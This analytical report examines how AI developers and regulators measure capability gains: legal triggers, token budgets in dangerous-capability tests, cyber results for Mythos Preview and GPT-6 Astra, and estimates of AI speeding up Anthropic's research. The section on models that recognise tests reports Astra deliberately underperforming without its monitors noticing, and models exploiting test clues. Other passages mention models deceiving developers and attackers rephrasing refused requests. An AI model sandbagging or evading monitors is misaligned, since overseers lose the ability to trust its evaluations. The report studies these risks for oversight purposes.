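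New information about security best explains the timing. The government changed course within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and one of the two offices that approached OpenAI was responsible for cyber security. Lovely had described a common view that Washington would act on AI only after a "warning shot", which might just be a credible demonstration that harmed nobody, and Mythos was close to that. Most of what officials heard in private briefings and what the government's own tests found is not public, so outsiders can't say how much each contributed.

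Mollick's argument is therefore most convincing for a government that does not regularly measure AI progress and waits until someone reports a danger, and much weaker as a claim about institutions in general.

### What triggers legal duties

Laws could reduce this dependence on surprise by setting duties in advance. Whether they do depends on what triggers a duty. Some triggers work even if nobody has noticed that a model has become more capable.

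| Trigger | Example | Does it work if nobody has noticed a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | Yes, but it misses gains from better harnesses, longer runs and larger teams |
| The developer's revenue | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but it says nothing about ability |
| A fixed date or interval | SB 53's reports on internal use, Illinois's audits | Yes, if the people doing the assessment look in the right place |
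| An incident | SB 53, RAISE Act | Only after something has gone wrong and someone has detected it |
| A result in an evaluation | Proposed federal bills | Only if the test can reveal the gain |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company can count these calculations before anyone has tried the model, so a model that crosses either threshold is hard to overlook.

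However, training computation is a poor guide to some of the gains that matter on long tasks. Anthropic's agents failed at their first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic moved them to a better platform, which added nothing to the training total. The total also stays the same when a customer pays for a thousand agents instead of one. A model trained below a training-computation threshold therefore stays below it, however much better people become at using the model.

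Revenue is even easier to check. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. These companies must publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks. A small company with a dangerous model and few customers would escape these duties, though this is probably rare at present because such a model costs so much to train.

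Incident reports provide information that neither threshold can. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But several of the incident types in SB 53 require a death or injury. One exception is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody might not meet any of the definitions.

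A less well-known part of SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models *internally*, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. This duty suits hidden gains better because it covers models the public has never seen and doesn't depend on a release or an accident. However, the developer does the assessment itself, and the state receives only a summary. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

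Evaluations come closest to measuring what a law is meant to control, and the leading federal proposals rely on them. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models before release, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law. For now, a June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and describes this as voluntary.

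A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Its effect would depend on someone recognising those traits in time.

How often a duty applies matters as well as what triggers it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 1.8-fold between two quarterly reports and tenfold between two annual audits. A requirement to test before release would cover gains that arrive with a new model, but not later gains from a better harness or models that the company does not release.

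## Do tests for dangerous capabilities reach what long, multi-agent runs can do?

Before releasing a model, the leading AI companies test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, attack well-defended computers or automate AI research. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add stronger safeguards. A company can release a model with lighter safeguards if it stays below a threshold, so the tests a model fails are often the most important results.

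### What a failed test can rule out

A model that breaks into a hardened system once has shown that it can, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, worked in a harness without the right tools, refused because of its safety training, or recognised the test and done badly on purpose. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and to rule out the others, testers have to give the model at least as much help as a determined attacker would.

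They also need enough attempts. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent standard satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

After five failures in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. That upper limit falls to 26 per cent after ten straight failures and 3 per cent after 100. A 26 per cent success rate would be enough for a criminal who can keep retrying. Long runs cost the most to repeat, so testers tend to make the fewest attempts at the tasks where they need the most.

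Refusals alone can determine whether a model's score crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical biological work, with a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI uses the higher figure because the model would answer a user who got round the safety training.

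### What the policies require

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Under the July 2025 text, testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and adjust how much computation the model can use so that they don't underestimate its capabilities. The table compares the Code with three companies' shorter policies, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

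| Policy | Aim of elicitation | Harness | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Match likely misusers | Equivalent to expected use | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| OpenAI | Approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model | Best available | Highest-capability settings |
| Anthropic | Extrapolate to a realistic attacker | Consider what an attacker's harness would add | No separate rule |
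| Google DeepMind | Assess systems that people are likely to build with the model | Suitable for that purpose | No separate rule |

None of the four specifies a number of tokens, dollars, hours or agents, so a company could run either one agent for an afternoon or 60 agents for two days and argue that it had followed the rules.

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because longer runs, further training or a different harness could bring out more ability. The results therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability, which would require an upper bound.

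According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 focuses less on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the model's overall risk, which Anthropic assesses in regular reports. A single failed test then matters less, though outsiders may find a broad judgment about risk harder to check than a score.

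Bloom and colleagues object to policies that treat a model's abilities as mainly a result of the computation and data used to train it. They argue that such policies become less effective as more progress comes from other sources, including the computation a model uses while it works and the system around it.

### A 20-hour attack on a simulated network

Cybersecurity is the best area for checking how much token budgets matter, because a computer can verify success and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models at many budgets. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testing only up to 2.5 million tokens, AISI's standard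 limit for its shorter tasks, would have recorded only failures.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

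Ten attempts are enough to show that both models can do the job, but too few to rank them, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get 96.3 per cent of steps right to finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

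These results came from a later, stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested. A company that tests an early version and releases a later one can therefore underestimate what its product can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared five models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early, probably because the remaining steps were beyond it. Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. The other three were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show how far they could get.

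The simulated networks are in some ways easier to attack than most real targets, because they are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI plans to add active defences.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI also has a larger collection of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons in the same way as METR but at 80 per cent reliability. The results depend heavily on the token limit.

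| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens, so the collection can no longer be used to measure the model's limit.

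A low token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A limit of a few million tokens therefore leaves too few to finish long tasks, so the test is least informative about the kind of work on which models have improved most visibly.

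The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As a rough illustration, a trend 60 per cent steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

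In this kind of work, success tends to rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. That is about five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50 per cent. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a 660-million-token attempt would cost less than $800 at the same prices. A serious criminal group could easily pay that, though a security test's budget might not allow for it.

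Short attempts can still use fewer tokens per success. In the same example, the short runs use up to 40 million and the long ones up to 167 million. An attacker would do better with many short attempts if the success rate were the same on every task. But AISI found that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million, so an average over all tasks hides the ones that need a long run.

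AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure is very high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Its lowest point indicates what an attack would cost an attacker who set the budget sensibly.

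### Where more computation adds little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised old parts of the transcript when it grew too long, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. The model was told whether each answer was right in half the runs and had to judge for itself in the rest. The table shows how much average scores rose between testers' usual token budget and the study's largest.

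| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

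Token budgets still matter in technical work, even though the two gains there were small. Testers already use large budgets for it, and AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores stopped rising almost at once as the budget grew. Extra tokens seem to help when a model can check its work, for example by running code, and a model usually can't check medical advice.

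Some models also waste extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one that hit its token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. When the testers raised the limit substantially, its success rate hardly changed.

Bigger budgets may help attackers more than the people investigating them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised agents' success on Cybench, which tests offensive skills, but made no meaningful difference on a defensive test in which agents investigated an attack from records of network activity. That is only one defensive test, though, and it didn't cover finding and fixing flaws before an attack, which is also part of defence.

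A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and testers can't know in advance whether a particular model will use one well. Newer models usually do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. On all six sets of tasks they compared, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five they solved those tasks more consistently. Costs fell less consistently. So a company that keeps the same modest token limit from one model to the next may miss more capability with each new model, even though every comparison looks fair.

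AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Mythos: finding flaws and using them

An attacker may need to find a security flaw, turn a known flaw into a working attack, or both. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review for Epoch AI of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Ho (2026) concluded that the model's jump in exploiting flaws was real but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

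Many organisations are slow to install security fixes, so a model that only exploits known flaws can still do them a lot of damage. Well-maintained systems are at risk mainly from flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic's experiment with teams of agents suggests that Mythos Preview is also better at finding flaws, since its team found far more than a team of Opus 4.8 agents. But the count doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker could use, or what other models would have found with more tokens.

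### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

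Some of the automated tests were of little use for this decision. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a web browser's code, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score can't show how much further a model could go, and OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training. On a newer internal test with 22 targets, all but one involving previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

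OpenAI's experts therefore tested Astra on widely used, hardened software. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but couldn't offer ideas or steer the search. Astra produced a working attack on an operating system within 12 hours. For a browser, it took 29 hours to attack a version successfully that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

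If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded a failure. The test is the clearest public case of a long run, with subagents available, producing a result that a shorter test would have missed. But OpenAI did not run the same task with a single agent, so it is unclear whether the subagents helped or one agent would have succeeded with enough time. The system card gives the hours but not the tokens, and has no information on whether other attempts failed.

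Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more cautious assessment of attacks on hardened targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Astra still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, solving 86 of 226 challenges to Sol's 34. On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent and Sol's was 27 per cent.

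This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, as OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened" and may have used very different budgets. Irregular's report gives neither a token limit nor the number of agents, so readers can't compare the budgets. Seven challenges are also very few, since a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would fail all seven about a fifth of the time. The difficulty ratings were predictions and may also be unreliable, as Sol solved 14 per cent of the challenges rated easy and 17 per cent of those rated hard.

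### Which danger tests use a team?

The tests of Astra are the clearest case of a company using a team of agents to test for a dangerous ability, but OpenAI describes a team only in the expert-led cyber tests, which used 64 subagents. For the automated tests, it reports tokens or numbers of attempts. One test allowed four independent attempts, but these are a weak substitute for a team because the agents can't divide the work or build on one another's findings.

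Anthropic also promotes its models for long or multi-agent work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the 30-hour proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 agents. The system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic judges that model's risks, includes tests of how well the model directs other agents. Neither is a test for dangerous capabilities. A model can be good at coordinating a proof without being more dangerous, and these results don't show what 1,000 agents could do to a hospital's network.

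AISI's published results don't fill this gap either. AISI gave its agents plenty of tokens, but ran them in a simple harness and measured separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that splitting the same budget between several shorter attempts would have helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the agent changes its surroundings as it works, such as hacking. A coordinated team differs from a set of separate attempts because its members can share what they learn.

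Testing one agent at a time can also miss behaviour that appears only in groups. METR's review of a July 2026 incident found coordinated behaviour among about 1,200 agents.

The Code of Practice seems to cover such tests, because it requires testing with a harness equivalent to the expected use. The natural reading is that a company selling a mode with dozens of subagents should test that mode for dangerous capabilities. But the Code doesn't say so explicitly, and a company could test the mode for cybersecurity risks but not for others.

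### Biology tests still rely on questions

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI tests for this with four sets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, 646 in all, mostly about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds, which OpenAI based on human experts' scores. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the sets because they are becoming too easy.

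Such questions measure knowledge a novice would need, but not whether an agent could guide a novice through weeks of work. An agent might answer well about one failed experiment but lose track of the project after ten. It might also do better than its answers suggest, by searching the literature, running calculations and checking its own plan. Even scores on question-based tests can depend on the budget, as the 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam shows.

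The Critical threshold involves helping an expert create a new kind of threat or completing the whole process without people. To test for this, OpenAI moved away from plain questions and had Astra predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra could run code in at least some of these tests. It fell short of all four score thresholds, several of which OpenAI calls preliminary. In one case it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, about the same as the older Sol's 0.529. OpenAI didn't report using a team of agents on these tests.

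SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, added some agentic tests. In one, agents had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol. On SecureBio's four sets of questions, Astra did about as well as Sol on one and worse on another. On the other two, it got the highest scores SecureBio had seen, but the system card doesn't give Sol's scores for them. So the clearest improvement over Sol was on the agentic test, although a single test is weak evidence.

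OpenAI also acknowledges that studies in real laboratories could change its assessment. These studies compare people doing practical work with and without AI, so they are a much more direct test of the danger. But they take months, and the company may have released another model by then.

Anthropic has also become less certain in its judgments. It judged that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns new ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

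### Cost and human comparisons

Computation is rarely the main expense. Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per run. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks could cost more than a million dollars.

Without timing how long experts take on a task, testers can report that a model solved it but not how much expert work the model replaces. AISI timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. Such timings are hard to get because people who can attempt a 32-hour hacking task are in demand elsewhere, and some who start won't finish.

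Biology tests probably still use questions partly because they make it quicker to compare a model with scientists. A scientist can answer dozens of questions in a day but would need weeks to complete a single realistic project. OpenAI compared Astra with 19 scientists on one set of questions and 12 on another.

New tests can also go out of date before they are ready. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in the six months it might take to write long tasks and find people to attempt them.

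Comparisons between people and agents are often unequal even when human data exists. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents and people try to reproduce machine-learning research. The people scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. The difference in time was defensible in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but a company that repeated the comparison now could easily underestimate its model.

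Testing teams of agents could change the balance of costs. The second Fermat proof would have cost at least $80,000 at list price. By the earlier calculation, even if ten runs on that scale all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

### Models that recognise tests

A larger token budget won't reveal what a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company instructed it to do so. A poor score and a clean record from the monitors are therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than they used to be, though the findings don't show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord.

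Anthropic has the same concern. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

Models can also pick up clues from a test without intending to deceive. In one biology test, a model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would. Using such a clue would make a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can't assume that the two kinds of error cancel out, because nobody knows how large either is.

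### How developers allow for uncertainty

Companies don't claim that their tests find every dangerous ability, and one response is to leave a safety margin. OpenAI counts refusals as successes and applies High safeguards in biology as a precaution, although it has not shown that Astra would help a novice. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its models will act harmfully on their own from "very low" to "low", saying it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

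A safety margin works only if it is larger than the test's error, and AISI's results suggest that error can be sevenfold. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the best models' time horizon by seven, so a company that tested at the lower budget and allowed for a threefold error would still have underestimated what the models could do at the higher one.

Google DeepMind relies partly on early warning tests, which are meant to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level. If a test gives its warning when a model's time horizon is a quarter of the dangerous length, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the company would have about seven months to prepare. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, and a jump of that size would eliminate nearly all of that preparation time.

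The most convincing reply is to add safeguards before anyone has confirmed that the model needs them. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it tightened access to the model, began monitoring all its agentic work and paused internal projects that didn't meet the new standard. It had taken similar steps in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology. With this approach, a company no longer has to wait for a successful attack before it acts. It still needs some reason for suspicion, from a test or an expert, and in Astra's case that came only after OpenAI had built the model and begun using it.

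The safeguards also have to work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test where users tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would have to get past OpenAI's other defences, such as account monitoring. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, and a long attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless.

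## How do developers judge whether AI is speeding up their own research?

AI companies watch for the danger that models will help build better models so effectively that safeguards can't keep up. This is the hardest threshold for outsiders to judge because no single task tests for it. Testers can find out whether a model can break into computers by giving it one to attack, but a research speedup builds up across a whole company as researchers run many agents at once for months, often using models the company hasn't released.

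Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for the danger of AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

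The first condition, like other claims about acceleration, is hard to check with test scores alone. Checking the second requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI. METR could randomly choose which tasks its volunteer developers did without AI, but a company competing with rivals is unlikely to make half its researchers work without it.

### Surveys, code and test scores

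The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask staff. Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos, based on a survey. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked the company in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about risk, because it had too few respondents, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys poorly. For instance, software developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

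Counting output avoids this problem, but output is hard to compare over time. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, since the same result can take very different amounts of code. Anthropic's first Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was seven times as long as its second.

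Trends in test scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work, but developers can't tell from them what caused a speed-up. The best score on Epoch AI's general index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch links this to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which came well before agents did much research. So a new training method invented by people can also roughly double the pace of improvement. Anthropic said that people were also behind the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, and that it had interviewed those involved to check. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as admitting that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

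### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to do better by combining all these kinds of evidence. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

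METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

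The main public evidence is a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic maintains, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the pace.

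The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

Unreleased models made an important difference to the result. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Someone who carefully tested every public model on its release day could still have missed the acceleration.

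According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The public can't check much of the case, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which the company said could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is perhaps METR's most alarming finding and one of the hardest to check.

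### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of their research speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

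Computation could matter in another way. A company uses it for experiments as well as for training its main models, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI credit for what these extra experiments achieved. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computation available for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to increase *C* in proportion, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. On a logarithmic scale, 45 per cent of the resulting gain then comes from computation. Applying the other 55 per cent to METR's estimate leaves AI with about 44 per cent of the acceleration, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

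This is a reasonable objection to the 80 per cent figure, although Anthropic might not have found the extra computation worth buying without AI to use it. The objection matters more for policy, because if experiments are a large part of the explanation, a government could slow progress by limiting the computation companies use for research, as Tadepalli suggests.

Cotra instead starts from the doubling of progress and estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labour to produce it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If better software and growing training computation had contributed equally to progress, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computation for experiments doesn't grow any faster, software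 progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by nine. With other assumptions, the figure can be as low as four. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

She observes that this fits Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also weak evidence because, on the same assumptions, METR's range of 1.3 to three corresponds to anything from a 2.6-fold to a 25-fold gain in labour, which includes even the fourfold gain from the earlier survey.

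### From "not yet" to "met"

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

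The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the error in any of these estimates, so the public wording made a distinction that the evidence couldn't support. METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concludes that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

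METR published this review on 5 November. In the same week, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic bases its decision on how fast it is progressing overall and on what it expects future models to do, not on what its current ones have done. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amended prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

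Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The prospectus is some reason to take Anthropic's statement seriously, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors, though investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating.

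### What OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

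eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure is the total running time of all the agents, including subagents and those working in parallel, divided by eight hours. It therefore means that agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours for each human workday, not that an agent did three days' worth of a person's research.

The total time agents spend running can rise without any gain in research. An agent that takes ten hours to do a job adds ten times as much to the total as one that takes an hour, and failed runs count as much as successful ones. The total can also understate what agents contribute, since they often finish a task several times faster than a person would.

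The work left to people also limits how much agents can speed up research, just as sequential work limits a large team of agents. If agents instantly finished half of what researchers do, research could be at most twice as fast. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

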